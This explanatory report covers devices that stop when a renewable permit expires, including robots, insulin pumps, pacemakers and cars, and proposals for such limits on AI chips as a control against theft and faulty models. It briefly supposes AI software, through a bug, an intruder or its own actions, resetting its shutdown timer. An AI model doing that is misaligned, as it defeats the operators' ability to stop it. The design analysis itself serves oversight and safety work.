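# Devices that stop when their permission expires: designing and judging time limits in AI-enabled hardware

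## What an expiring device is and why people build one

An expiring device is a machine that stops, or does less, when its permission reaches a set limit and nobody has renewed it. The limit may be a calendar date, the number of seconds since the last contact with an operator, or an amount of use. Some robots, household solar kits and graphics processors already work this way, and a few researchers propose building the same mechanism into the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI).

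Spot, a four-legged inspection robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, is one example. AI models run both the robot and the software that manages a fleet of them, according to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 with new Spot Cam* (2026). An operator's program can load a rule onto Spot and must then keep sending short "check-in" messages to prevent the rule from taking effect. Under a sample rule in *Keepalive Service*, a page of Boston Dynamics' programmers' manual, the robot records the event after 10 seconds without a check-in, begins an automatic return after 15, cuts power to its motors after 25, and switches itself off entirely after 60. Each check-in resets the timer to zero, and if the check-ins end, the robot stops without anyone sending an order. Spot can also run without such a rule.

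A stricter service on the same robot lets the motors run only while every registered controller has checked in within its own time limit. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, each check-in must also answer a challenge. The robot sends a number, and the controller returns it with every binary digit flipped. A wrong answer does not reset the timer. A correct answer shows that a live program is at the other end, but not who runs it, because anyone can flip digits. Spot handles identity in a separate step. This service, too, has been optional since version 3.3 of the software.

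Spot also has a much slower limit, set by its software licence. The file that defines the licence provides for a serial number, first and last valid dates, a list of licensed features and a status of "expired" (Boston Dynamics, 2022). According to *Boston Dynamics Spot Software Release Version 3.1*, the reseller Sphere Drones' copy of the maker's release notes, Spot can fetch new licences from a company server, or a technician can load them by hand where the local network has no internet connection.

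*Expiry-based shutdown* is the general name for designs in which a device stops or reduces its function unless someone renews a permission before a set limit. A *permit* is the signed digital message that allows a device to run for a stated time or amount of use (writers on AI chips usually call it a license). Its *validity period* runs from a successful renewal until the permit expires. The *renewal interval* is the time between a successful renewal and the next scheduled attempt. It is normally shorter than the validity period, so that a failed attempt leaves time for another. Some designs add a *grace period* after expiry, in which the device still works, usually with warnings.

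What a device does when its permission expires depends on its *safe state*, the condition in which a stopped or limited device does least harm. Turning off immediately is not always safest. When Spot loses communication on a staircase, it walks off the stairs before it sits down and powers off. Designers also have to accept some risk of two errors: a *wrongful stop*, when a device that should be running shuts down because its renewal failed, and a *missed stop*, when a device keeps running after its permission should have ended.

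### Fixed lifetimes and renewable permissions

The simplest design has one end date that nobody can move. Geer's *Re: Printers* (2008), a post to a security mailing list, argues for this design in some embedded systems, the small computers inside printers, cameras and other appliances. If such a device has no interface for remote management, nobody can repair a flaw discovered late, because there will be too many devices and some will be out of reach. Geer concluded that a device without this interface must be "certain to die no later than some fixed time".

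A fixed lifetime is crude because it stops sound devices along with faulty ones. A renewable permission lets someone review the device at each renewal and decide whether it should keep running. The clearest large-scale example is pay-as-you-go solar power, which doesn't involve AI. Families without a grid connection, mostly in East Africa and South Asia, buy solar kits on instalments. PayJoy's *Pay-As-You-Go, from solar kits to smartphones*, a vendor's account, gives typical terms of $25 upfront, then $0.40 a day for 12 months; when the prepaid time runs out, the kit shuts itself off until the next payment. *Pay-as-you-go models* (2020), a brief from the International Renewable Energy Agency, reports that around 8 million people gained access to energy through pay-as-you-go schemes between 2015 and 2020.

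These kits also show that a device can renew its permission without a network connection of its own. Angaza's *How Secure Pay-As-You-Go Keycode Systems Operate* describes a customer who receives a code by text message, travels home, and enters it there. The home may have no mobile coverage, so the kit has to check the code by itself.

Renewable permissions on computing equipment tend to be gentler. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, which lets virtual machines use a graphics processor, starts at full capability and slows down over time if the machine fails to obtain a licence. Robovision's *View license details* describes an industrial vision platform where nobody can start a new inference (a run of the AI model on fresh data) once the licence has expired, but an inference already under way continues. This helps a customer with a production line to run, but it would be a failure if the purpose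 were to withdraw a dangerous model.

A device can also stop on a date nobody chose for it, because a certificate somewhere in the system has expired.

### Signatures, certificates and chains

A digital signature is a string of bits that a computer calculates from a message and a secret number called a private key. In the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, from the US standards agency NIST, each signer has a private key for generating signatures and a matching public key for verifying them. Verification establishes who signed the data and that nobody has changed it since.

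Suppose an operator wants robot 4172 to run until 30 June. A server writes a message saying so, runs it and the private key through a signing algorithm to produce a signature, and sends the robot the message and signature. The robot runs both through a verification algorithm with the public key, which returns valid or invalid. If someone changed "June" to "July" in transit, the result is invalid. Anyone may know the public key, because it doesn't help them forge a new date. The signature provides authenticity and integrity but, as IEEE's *Digital signatures* notes, does not hide the message. Secrecy requires separate encryption.

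A cheat can still record a genuine permit and replay it later. This gains nothing if the permit has an end date and the device has a reliable clock, but if the permit grants an amount of use, replaying it would grant that amount again. The usual defense is a *nonce*, a number used once. The device generates a new one for each request and accepts only a reply whose signature covers it.

Spot already relies on signatures for its own software. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024), the robot authenticates every program before running it and stops operating if the check fails. It installs an update only after verifying a signature made with a key the company controls.

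All this assumes that the device has the right public key. The device can check this with a *certificate*, a signed statement that ties a key to an identity, normally with a start date and an end date. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) defines the internet's standard for certificates and for lists of cancelled ones.

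Certificates usually come in chains. The manufacturer starts the chain with a root key, and it locks away the private half and seldom uses it, because anyone who stole it could forge every certificate below. The factory stores the public half in every device as the *trust anchor*, the key the device uses to check all the others. The root key signs a certificate for an *intermediate*, a key kept on a guarded server for routine signing. The intermediate signs a *device certificate* for each robot, which ties that robot's own key to its serial number.

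When a robot requests a renewal, it sends the permit server its device certificate and the intermediate's certificate. The server uses the intermediate's public key to check the signature on the device certificate, and the root's public key to check the signature on the intermediate's certificate. It also compares the dates on both certificates with its clock. The robot can run the same kind of check on a permit, from its trust anchor down to the key that signed the permit. Either check fails if any signature in the chain is invalid or any certificate has expired.

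A certificate can become an accidental off-switch. Ten thousand robots may hold device certificates that run to 2040, but if the intermediate certificate above them expires in 2030, every robot fails the check on the same day. That end date was set as routine key maintenance, but the devices stop anyway, as owners of Google's second-generation Chromecast streaming devices found in March 2025.

Expiry is different from *revocation*, which is a message that cancels a permission before its end date. A certificate authority (the body that issues certificates) typically revokes a certificate by adding it to a signed list, which anyone relying on the certificate has to fetch. If the list doesn't arrive, a cancelled certificate may keep working, whereas a device that needs renewals will stop if they don't arrive, even when nothing is wrong with it.

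### The argument for default-off

Sending a robot an order to stop is quick and easy, but the order will not arrive if the robot is out of range or a thief has put it in a metal-lined van. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip design that addresses this problem. Nobody has a reliable way to deliver an "off" signal to chips in unknown places, behind physical shielding, with no internet connection. The design therefore lets a chip work only if it has recently received a valid permit. Shielding a stolen chip also blocks its renewals, so the chip stops without the operator having to send a message or know where it is.

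Geer's post suggests a further advantage. Geer argued that an unreachable device needs a fixed lifetime, but also worried about devices with a remote management interface, because a skilled opponent will concentrate on that interface and, once inside, use it to keep control unnoticed. Geer proposed a device that could refuse commands. In a later talk (Kill Screen has a copy), Geer applied both halves of the argument to cheap home routers, whose code was on average four to five years old. An attacker who took them over could erase their built-in software and leave them unable to restart.

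A renewable permit falls between Geer's two cases. It needs a channel into the device, but that channel can be limited to extending the time. An intruder who takes over the channel without the signing key cannot create permits but can withhold them, which is enough to cause many wrongful stops.

The argument for default-off has limits. Default-off makes stopping certain but delays it, so a stolen robot with six days left on its permit can work for six more days. The argument also assumes that the thief cannot bypass the check or obtain a renewal by fraud. It is strongest for devices that may become unreachable. For a robot on a warehouse network, near its supervisor, a stop command is faster and default-off adds little. Many designers would probably want both mechanisms.

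The drawback of default-off is that a lost renewal has the same effect as an order to stop. A device that receives nothing cannot distinguish a deliberate refusal from a broken antenna or a crashed server. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, Spot's software stop turns off motor power both when a controller fails to check in and when it checks in but denies permission.

Even when the network is working, a client of NVIDIA's licence system cannot obtain a licence if its clock and the server's differ by more than 10 minutes. This commonly happens because one of the two machines did not adjust when daylight saving time began or ended, and it can leave a paying customer without a licence. Petrie accepts that severed communications are a risk and recommends permits that last for days, to allow time to restore the link or deliver permits by another route. Longer permits reduce wrongful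 stops, but they also give a thief more days to use a stolen device.

### Why put a limit on AI-enabled devices

One reason to build an expiring device is to withdraw a faulty model. The robots in a fleet normally run copies of the same model, so a perception flaw in one is present in all of them, including any that missed updates while in storage. If each permit names the model version it covers, the operator can stop renewing permits for the faulty version, and every robot running it must then update or stop. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a similar mechanism for AI chips, in which a security module blocks any chip without up-to-date software, forcing users to install fixes for known vulnerabilities.

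A model can also go out of date without containing any error. The people who validated a delivery robot's vision system tested it on streets with that year's vehicles, road markings and weather. As conditions change, the test results become a less reliable guide to how the robot will behave, and the robot may show no sign of this. An end date forces someone to test again, but a fixed date is imprecise because a model may go out of date in a month or stay sound for years.

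The best-documented reason to build an expiring device is the risk of theft and diversion. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips in about eight months (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, citing the department's announcement). Export rules are hard to enforce once a chip has crossed the border, but a chip that needs a renewed permit would still stop working without one. CNAS notes that hardware licences of this kind already exist in some commercial settings, but cautions that these mostly do not have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

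Whatever the reason for the limit, the countdown has to run in a part of the device that the AI software cannot alter. Otherwise, a bug, an intruder's instructions or the model's own actions could lead the software to reset the timer and cancel the limit.

### An invented fleet

Some questions about expiring devices come down to arithmetic, so it helps to have an example with numbers. A company runs 10,000 delivery robots on the pavements of several cities. The company and all its figures are invented. The robots all use the same navigation model and renew their permits over the mobile network from a single permit service. One intermediate certificate authority issued all their device certificates.

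Suppose each of 10,000 robots has a permit that lasts one day and tries once a day to renew it, and 99.9% of attempts succeed. Then an average of 10 robots stop wrongfully each day, which adds up to about 3,650 stops a year. They stop in different streets, and a small crew with a van can collect them. But if the intermediate certificate lapses and the permit service starts to reject the robots' certificates, every renewal fails and all 10,000 robots stop within a day.

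## Deciding what stops and in what state

When a delivery robot's permit expires, the damage depends largely on where the robot is. A robot that stops in its depot is a nuisance, but one that stops halfway across a road may cause a crash. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 robots, and each spends 2% of the day crossing roads and cuts its motors as soon as its permit expires. About 200 would stop in front of traffic. If the robots finished crossing first, almost none would, and those 200 would run perhaps 30 seconds past the end of their day-long permits.

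The designer's first task is therefore to list, for each moment in the device's use, the harm from stopping and the harm from running on, to bystanders as well as to the owner. A robot that sits down across a dropped kerb does its operator little harm, but it may force a wheelchair user into the road. The designer then uses the list to choose the safe state, which may differ from one moment to the next.

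### Weighing a stop against a delay

A rough calculation helps where the two harms conflict. Let *h* be the average harm a device does for each minute it runs past expiry, and *t* the number of minutes it needs to reach a better place to stop. A delay is worthwhile if

*h* × *t* < (harm from stopping here) − (harm from stopping there)

Suppose the robot company rates how bad it is to stop in each place, giving a crossing 1,000 points, the pavement 1 and the depot 0. Clearing the crossing takes half a minute and lowers the score by 999 points, so the robot should do it unless each minute of running past expiry adds more than 1,998 points. Driving home from the pavement takes 40 minutes and lowers the score by 1 point, so it is worthwhile only if each minute adds less than 0.025 points. The scores are guesses, but the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 80,000, so the guesses would have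 to be badly wrong before stopping on the crossing became the better choice.

The value of *h* is harder to estimate because it depends on why nobody renewed the permit. If the customer paid late, *h* is close to zero. If the operator has found a flaw that makes the robot miss pedestrians, *h* could be large. A missing renewal looks the same in both cases. The designer can choose one response that is tolerable for every likely reason, or have each permit specify in advance what the robot does when it expires. An operator who discovers a dangerous flaw could then issue permits with a stricter response, although these would not reach robots already out of contact.

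### Five responses

Designers have roughly five responses to choose from, and they differ mainly in how soon the device's behaviour changes.

The mildest option is to let the device run and withhold only its updates. Personal computers with expired Secure Boot certificates, which are used to verify start-up software, are an example because they still start. This option suits a device that people depend on and whose risk grows slowly as its software ages. It does nothing against theft, since a stolen device still works without updates.

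A second option is to refuse the next start, as Robovision's vision platform does by blocking only new inferences. This is a good choice where an interruption would spoil work or injure someone, and where a person can deal with the refusal before anything is in motion. But a server that nobody restarts may run for a year after its permit expires. Refusing to start is also close to the worst response for equipment like a defibrillator on a station wall, which is almost always switched off and must start in an emergency.

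Letting the device finish its task and then stop keeps it from running indefinitely, provided the task has an end. This suits brief, predictable hazards, such as a road crossing or a lift ride. Similarly, some Medtronic pacemakers keep measuring the battery during a magnetic resonance scan but hold back the replacement warning until a clinician ends the scan mode. The designer needs to set a maximum duration for the task, and the part of the device that runs the countdown has to enforce it, because AI software that could define its own task could also prolong it.

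The fourth response is to reduce the device's function straight away, such as by lowering its speed, shrinking its working area or turning off some features. This is often the best choice when people rely on the device and a full stop would hurt them. The reduced state needs as much testing as the normal one, and it has to remove the function that causes the harm. Slowing a chip to a fraction of its speed, for example, does not stop it from training a model.

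Stopping at once is right when each further second of operation is dangerous and the device is stable without power. A robot arm with people inside its safety fence is a fair example, as long as its brakes hold the load without power.

A design can also go through several of these in order. Spot's sample check-in rule does so within 60 seconds, while an insulin pump takes much longer.

### An insulin pump with an 80-hour limit

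The Omnipod 5 is a small insulin pump, called a pod, that sticks to the skin. Its software adjusts the dose using readings from a separate glucose sensor. The wearer replaces the pod about every three days, and a timer enforces the limit. Putting on a new pod renews the permission, without a server.

An insulin pump can injure its wearer by stopping too soon or by running too long. According to Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025), an interruption in delivery can lead to high blood sugar and to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Insulet's *Quick Start Guide Omnipod DASH* (2022), for an earlier model, lists four insulins as compatible with the pod for up to 72 hours and a fifth, Apidra, for only 48. A 72-hour timer would therefore run too long for Apidra, and people using that insulin would have to remember the earlier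 deadline themselves.

The limit also stops a pod with a fault that its own checks can miss for days. If the tube under the skin becomes blocked while the pod is delivering its lowest rate, 0.05 units an hour, Insulet says the alarm typically sounds after 51 hours and at most after 80 hours, when the pod expires anyway.

The wearer can set a reminder for 1 to 24 hours before expiry; the default is 4. The pod beeps every hour after 72 hours and every 5 minutes after 79 hours. At 80 hours it stops delivering and sounds a continuous tone. Full delivery continues until then, so the last 8 hours work as a grace period.

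Eight hours of warning is a little short because it can run out overnight. Someone who starts a pod at 8 p.m. on Monday hears the first hourly beep at 8 p.m. on Thursday and stops receiving insulin at 4 a.m. on Friday. The optional reminder lets the wearer replace the pod at a better time. The pod needs its own alarm because a phone out of range receives no alert, and a sleeping phone in range may take up to 6 minutes to sound one.

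The pod's second timer is much more like a renewable permission. With "Pod Shut-Off" enabled, the wearer must unlock the app at least once in a chosen period of 1 to 24 hours. If they don't, the pod beeps every minute for 15 minutes and then stops delivering insulin. The feature presumably protects people who might lose consciousness while insulin continues to flow. But a wearer who chooses 10 hours must unlock the app at least every 10 hours, even overnight, and anyone who sleeps through the warning stops receiving insulin. Insulet leaves the feature off by default and tells users to consult a clinician before changing the setting.

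Insulet is far more lenient about lost connections. The pod keeps delivering when the phone is not nearby. If the app has not reached the company's network for 7 days, it displays a message asking the user to connect, and nothing else changes. If the phone runs an operating system that the company has not finished testing, the user gets a daily notice and treatment continues.

The company is stricter about an app version it no longer supports. It blocks the app and shows a screen with an option to deactivate any pod in use. A wearer who neither deactivates the pod nor switches to another treatment risks getting too much insulin or too little, because the pod can keep delivering insulin while the wearer has no access to the controls. Deleting the app also leaves the pod active, and the wearer has to peel it off to stop the insulin. Since blocking the controls does not stop the device, a hazard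 list should treat the controller and the device it controls separately.

### A sensor with 12 hours' grace

Continuous glucose sensors stop in a simpler way. The G7, from the American company Dexcom, is worn on the skin and sends readings to a phone or receiver. According to Dexcom's *Can the sensor be restarted after 10 days?*, a session lasts up to 10 days, followed by a 12-hour grace period in which the readings continue. The wearer must then fit a new sensor, because the old one cannot be restarted. A newer version runs for up to 15 days, with the same 12-hour grace period (Dexcom, 2025).

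The wearer can check the remaining time at any point, and Dexcom sends alerts as the session and the grace period near their ends. A last alert, when the grace period ends, warns that there will be no readings or alerts until the user starts a new sensor, according to Dexcom's manual. The 12-hour grace period is long enough to cover a night whatever time the session ends, but the pod's 8 hours may not be.

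The sensor ends by giving no readings, which is probably the right final state for a measuring instrument. People choose insulin doses from these readings without a confirming finger-prick test, so a worn-out sensor that kept sending plausible but wrong numbers could lead to a wrong dose. A blank screen at least prompts the wearer to measure another way. However, a stopped sensor can no longer warn of a dangerous low during the night.

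The sensor's shutoff also affects other equipment. Some insulin pumps rely on readings from the G7. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Automatic Sensor Shut-Off with Dexcom G7 CGM* explains that its t:slim X2 pump cannot adjust insulin automatically once the readings end, so a full stop in the sensor reduces what the pump can do. For any AI device whose output feeds another machine, the list of harms has to include those caused when connected equipment stops or carries on without information.

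### A pacemaker that changes mode

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. Its battery life sets its time limit, but it can't simply turn off when the battery runs low. Medtronic's *Explant of Implantable Devices at End of Service* (2024), a letter from the American manufacturer to clinicians, explains why continuing to run is also unsafe. As the battery empties, the transistors that control pacing and sensing no longer receive enough current and behave unpredictably. The replacement warning generally comes one to six months before the end of service, depending on the device.

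Medtronic's *W1DR01 Azure XT DR*, which covers a current model, sets the first warning at a battery voltage of 2.63 volts or less on three daily measurements in a row. In a typical patient, the pacemaker then runs for about six more months. Medtronic pacemakers with a two-stage timetable keep their normal settings for the first three months, then switch to a simpler mode, VVI, at 65 beats a minute for about three more. A normal two-chamber mode coordinates the upper and lower chambers of the heart, while VVI paces only a lower chamber, and only when the pacemaker detects no natural beat. An older model has a single stage. Medtronic's *P1501DR EnRhythm DR* describes a switch to VVI at 65 beats a minute as soon as the replacement indicator appears, with about three months of operation left.

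The warning goes to more than one person. The FDA, the US medical regulator, issued a safety notice about batteries that ran down early in some Medtronic pacemakers. The notice describes an alert that goes to both patient and clinic when the battery falls below a set level, provided a clinician has switched alerts on.

VVI keeps most patients safe, but some tolerate it badly. When the chambers lose coordination, a patient may develop pacemaker syndrome, with fatigue, faintness or worsening heart failure. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, a medical review, cites two large trials in which such symptoms affected 16% of patients by 12 months and 26% by 18 months. Those periods are much longer than the final three months of a battery, so the figures probably overstate the risk of a short spell in VVI. The harm is still real, and *Adverse clinical events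 caused by pacemaker battery depletion* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) reports two cases and lists pacemaker syndrome among its keywords.

A fallback mode can also fail completely in an unusual patient. Hansen's *Impact of Recommended Replacement Time Pacing Behavior in a Pacemaker* describes a man whose lower-chamber pacemaker wire had failed years earlier. His doctors had set the device to pace only the upper chamber, which worked well because his heart still carried the beat downwards on its own. On 9 June 2022 the battery reached its replacement threshold, and the device switched automatically and permanently to VVI, which paced through the failed wire. It sent pulses of 0.5 volts, but the last records showed that this wire needed 6 volts to trigger a beat, so he had essentially no pacing support. His heart rate was in the 40s, he reported no symptoms, and surgeons replaced the device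 eight days after the switch.

PaceMate, the monitoring company that employs Hansen, supported the article, and the text advertises its service. This is some reason to discount the article's praise for remote monitoring, but not its account of the order in which the settings changed. The previous check had estimated 10 months of remaining battery life, with a range from less than 1 month to 20. PaceMate had already moved from quarterly to monthly checks, but the device still switched settings before anyone had changed the plan. Hansen recommends asking beforehand whether VVI is safe for the patient and replacing the device early if it isn't. The same question applies to a robot with custom equipment or at an unusual site. A fallback that the manufacturer tested for the typical installation can be useless to a customer who has worked around a broken part.

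A device can expire falsely even without a network. In 2011 the British medical regulator, the MHRA, issued an alert about the EnRhythm pacemaker. A software update had introduced a new threshold that could trigger an unexpected replacement indicator in some devices, according to FDAnews' *MHRA Issues Medical Device Alert for Implantable Pacemaker* (2011). In that model the indicator also changes the pacing, so a bad threshold could both raise a false alarm and put a patient into the reduced mode too soon.

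According to *Device–device interference triggered by an abandoned pacemaker*, a case report, most pacemakers fall back to a different mode and rate at the replacement point, and the details vary by manufacturer and even by model. Implantable defibrillators, which deliver a shock to stop a dangerous rhythm, keep their pacing settings and their treatments for fast rhythms.

### Why a car has to keep driving in order to stop

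A moving car is different because cutting its power doesn't make it safe. The car still has its speed, and it may have lost the systems that steer and brake it. Engineers call the acceptable end state a *minimal risk condition*, in which the vehicle is at rest in a place and manner that keep the chance of a crash low. The *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the driving that gets it there. GlobalAutoRegs defines this manoeuvre as an automated response that keeps the vehicle safe when the driver does not respond to a demand to take over.

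UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car in place of the driver. When the system reaches a limit, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take control. At the same moment, it must suspend any film or other activity on the car's built-in screens so that the warning is hard to overlook. The driver can override the system at any time. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must stop the car itself. In ordinary driving, the car must also restore a lost following distance without harsh braking, unless there is an emergency, according to a copy of the original rules on the legal site Lexploria.

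Later amendments made the job harder. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records amendments, in force since January 2023, that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres. At that speed a car covers 36 metres a second. Drivers behind also need to know that the car is about to stop, and a separate proposal for automated steering systems would turn on the hazard lights automatically during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

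The regulation covers drivers who fail to respond, but an expired permit raises the same difficulty. The car needs its sensors, steering, brakes and driving software to stop safely, so the permit must not control all of them together. A designer has to let permission to continue a journey expire without ever removing the car's ability to end one. This is awkward when the permit lapsed because the driving model is faulty, since stopping may depend on that model. A simpler backup that can hold the lane and brake would reduce the dependence, but it would add hardware and another system to test.

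It is usually better to avoid stopping on the road, which is not always harmless, as robotaxis that stalled together in traffic have shown. Before setting off, the car can check that its permit will last for the expected journey plus a margin, and not start if it will not. A permit with 50 minutes left would not cover a 40-minute trip with a 20-minute margin. The stopping manoeuvre is then a backup for journeys that overrun.

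### Where "off" fails as a default

The case for switching a device off is strongest when nobody is relying on it and it stays put without power. A parked delivery robot meets both conditions. So does an AI chip in the middle of a training run, provided the software has saved its progress, because the owner mostly loses time and money. But an hour later the same chip might be answering queries for a hospital, and the manufacturer can't know that when choosing what the chip does when its permission expires.

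The default does not work for some other devices. A pacemaker patient may need the device for the next heartbeat. A moving car, or a Spot robot halfway up a staircase, needs power to reach a stable position. Medtronic treats accidental shutdown as a hazard, and on one external temporary pacemaker it requires the user to push and hold the power button to turn the device off.

A device that has been turned off may not stay off, either. When doctors fit a new pacemaker, they sometimes deactivate the old one and leave it in the body. *Device–device interference triggered by an abandoned pacemaker* warns that such a unit can switch itself back to active pacing when its battery reaches the replacement point. Its software treats active pacing as the safe state, which is no longer right once the patient has a second pacemaker. Whoever retires a device has to check what its fallback will do later.

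Designers also have to decide how a device restarts. When a planned pause in insulin delivery ends, the Omnipod 5 sounds an alarm and waits for the wearer to restart delivery. A delivery robot whose renewal arrives an hour late should perhaps wait too, since by then someone may be leaning over it or trying to carry it out of the way. An automatic restart makes more sense for a sensor too remote for anyone to visit.

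An expired device need not run indefinitely. The insulin pod eventually stops, even though stopping can hurt the wearer, because continuing to run also becomes dangerous, and the wearer has had hours of warning and has another way to take insulin. Stopping is much easier to defend once the designer has provided the warning and the alternative. The table shows how this works for seven devices and functions; the last row is a proposal for the invented fleet.

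| Device or function | Harm from stopping | Harm from running on | Response | Who is warned, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulet's Omnipod 5 pod | High blood sugar, possibly ketoacidosis | Ageing insulin; a hidden blockage | Full delivery to 80 hours, then a stop | Wearer: optional reminder 1–24 hours before expiry, hourly beeps from 72 hours, every 5 minutes from 79 |
| Omnipod 5 app without a network connection | Loss of control over doses | Missed software fixes | Lose updates only | Wearer: a message after 7 days |
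| Dexcom's G7 sensor | No readings or low-glucose alerts; a linked pump stops adjusting | Possible wrong readings, and so wrong doses | 12 more hours of readings, then a stop with no restart | Wearer: before the session ends, before the grace period ends, and at the final stop |
| Medtronic's two-stage pacemakers | A dangerously slow heartbeat | Erratic pacing as the battery fails | Reduced function after about three months, then end of service | Clinic and patient, if alerts are on: months before end of service |
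| Car with automated lane keeping | A collision; people stranded in traffic | A crash beyond the system's limits | Controlled stop in a minimal risk condition | Driver: at the transition demand. Other road users: during the stop, if hazard lights come on |
| Spot under the sample check-in rule | A fall; a blocked passage | A moving robot with no supervisor | Return at 15 seconds, motors off at 25, fully off at 60 | Operator: through a log entry at 10 seconds |
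| Invented delivery robot | A crash on a crossing; a blocked pavement | Depends on the reason: slight for late payment, serious for a perception flaw | Clear the crossing, move to the side of the pavement, then stop | Dispatcher: at the first failed renewal. Passers-by: lights before the robot moves aside |

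## Building the countdown and the renewal

A delivery robot that should stop one day after its last renewal needs a way to measure a day. This is easy while the robot is running, but harder if someone takes the battery out at noon and puts it back at six. The robot then has to determine that six hours have passed, or respond sensibly without that information.

### What a device can count

The most familiar limit is a calendar date. If a permit runs until 30 June, the device has to keep track of the date, so it needs a *real-time clock*, a small circuit that keeps time on its own battery while the rest of the device is off. A date lets the operator tell from the permit when the device will stop. It also makes it harder for owners to save up permits and use them all at once, which is partly why *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues,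 2025) proposes clocks in AI chips.

A clock that runs slow lengthens every permit, and changes in temperature or the power supply can alter its rate. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip could continuously correct for temperature and pressure, and delete its own keys if the sensors report something abnormal. Deleting the keys seems too severe for a delivery robot, which could have to go back to the factory after one hot afternoon in a van. Stopping and requesting the correct time would probably be enough.

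With a limit on use, the device counts hours of running, kilometres or calculations, and stops when the total reaches the permitted amount. It needs a meter that the user cannot reset and a memory that keeps the total without power. The meter needs no battery of its own, because there is nothing to count while the device is off. The weakness is that a device in storage never gets closer to its limit. A stolen robot with 50 hours left can be stored for two years and still run for 50 hours, using a navigation model that is two years old.

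The time since last contact, which Spot's check-in rule uses, is the simplest thing to count because the device doesn't need to know the date. But an ordinary timer loses its count when the power fails. The cautious rule is to treat every restart as an expiry and wait for renewal. This suits a warehouse robot with a supervisor nearby, but it would cause a wrongful stop at every battery change in a device out of network range.

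A clock that keeps running while the device is off solves this, and it still doesn't need to track the date. Pay-as-you-go solar kits use such a clock. EnAccess' *Requirements for OpenPAYGO Tokens*, part of an open design for these kits, calls only for a counter that rises by one every second and drifts by less than about 6 hours a year, or roughly a minute a day. If the customer can disconnect the main battery, the kit needs a backup battery for the clock and at least 96 bits of memory on the same supply. If the backup battery fails, the clock stops and the memory is erased, which presumably helps the kit detect that its clock is no longer accurate.

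### Counters that only go up

A use limit depends on a *monotonic counter*, which can rise but never fall, even across a restart. But permanent memory wears out. If a memory cell tolerates 100,000 writes, it wears out in a little over a day when the device saves its running time every second, but lasts 11 years when the device saves every hour.

If the count is saved only once an hour, a robot that loses power 59 minutes after a save loses its record of those minutes, and its owner could gain running time by cutting the power. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. A capacitor can store enough charge to power the chip while it copies the latest count into permanent memory. Without a capacitor, the chip can round its count up at every start. If it adds a full hour each time, a robot that restarts three times a day could lose up to three hours of permitted running time a day,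 which would be hard to justify to an owner who has paid by the hour.

The chip can count rare events by burning a tiny fuse for each one. Nobody can restore a burnt fuse, so the count cannot fall. But a chip with 365 fuses could record daily renewals for only one year, or weekly renewals for seven.

Every counter also has a largest value. A counter with *n* bits that ticks *r* times a second runs out after 2ⁿ/*r* seconds. A 64-bit counter that ticks a million times a second lasts more than 500,000 years. But if an AI chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the meter counts each one, 64 bits last only about five hours. So the meter has to count in larger units, such as billions of operations, or use more bits.

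The designer must also decide whether a counter stops at its maximum or returns to zero. The YubiKey, a small device for logging in to computers, does both. According to Yubico's *OTPs Explained*, its use counter stops at the maximum, which it would take 18 years to reach at five uses a day. Its session timer has 24 bits and ticks about eight times a second, so it returns to zero after about 24 days, and Yubico warns users of the timer to allow for this. A counter of used permits should stop at its maximum, because if it returned to zero, every old permit would look new.

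### Two countdowns nobody intended

The Boeing 787 had a countdown that its designers did not intend. After a laboratory test, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, published an urgent order in the Federal Register (2015). A software counter in each generator control unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which put the unit into failsafe mode. If the crew had powered up the four main units together, all four would enter failsafe mode at the same moment, in any phase of flight, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power. The order does not give the counter's size, but a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second would overflow after 2³¹ hundredths, or 248.6 days.

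The FAA told airlines to switch off the electrical power at least every 120 days, at a cost of $85 in labour each time. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later replaced this routine with new software. The failsafe was probably a reasonable response to a fault in a single unit, but it became dangerous when all the units reached the same count at the same time. Restarting the aircraft gave it another 248 days, and a permit timer must not let a restart extend the permission in this way.

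Many devices get the time as well as their position from the Global Positioning System (GPS), which has a countdown that its engineers knew about. Its main civil signal gives the date as a 10-bit week number, which returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or 19.7 years, according to the official page *GPS Week Number Rollover*. This happened in August 1999 and again on 6 April 2019. Receivers that did not allow for it could calculate the wrong date.

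New York City's government wireless network failed that night. Agencies including the police and fire departments used it for voice, video and data. Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019) reports that the network's radio nodes lost their connection to the satellites, ran for a while on stored time, and dropped out one by one as the stored time expired. The city did not fully restore the network until 17 April. The failure affected about 10 agencies. Inside GNSS's *GPS Rollover Hamstrings New York City Wireless Network* cites a newspaper report that officials lost their connection to traffic lights at 12,389 places.

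The US Department of Homeland Security had issued a warning a year earlier, and corrected firmware was already available. But installing it meant visiting every node site, and the city's contractor had not raised this option beforehand. Gartner worked quickly from interviews and documents and did no forensic testing, so its list of causes is less certain than its timeline. The stored time acted as a grace period, but it lasted only hours, which is of little use when a technician has to drive to each site to make the repair.

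Some repairs only postpone the problem. Tom's Guide's *GPS Flaw* quotes the US Naval Observatory on a common fix, in which a manufacturer writes a new reference date into the receiver. This delays the receiver's rollover to an unknown day. Newer receivers count weeks with 13 bits, which takes 157 years to roll over.

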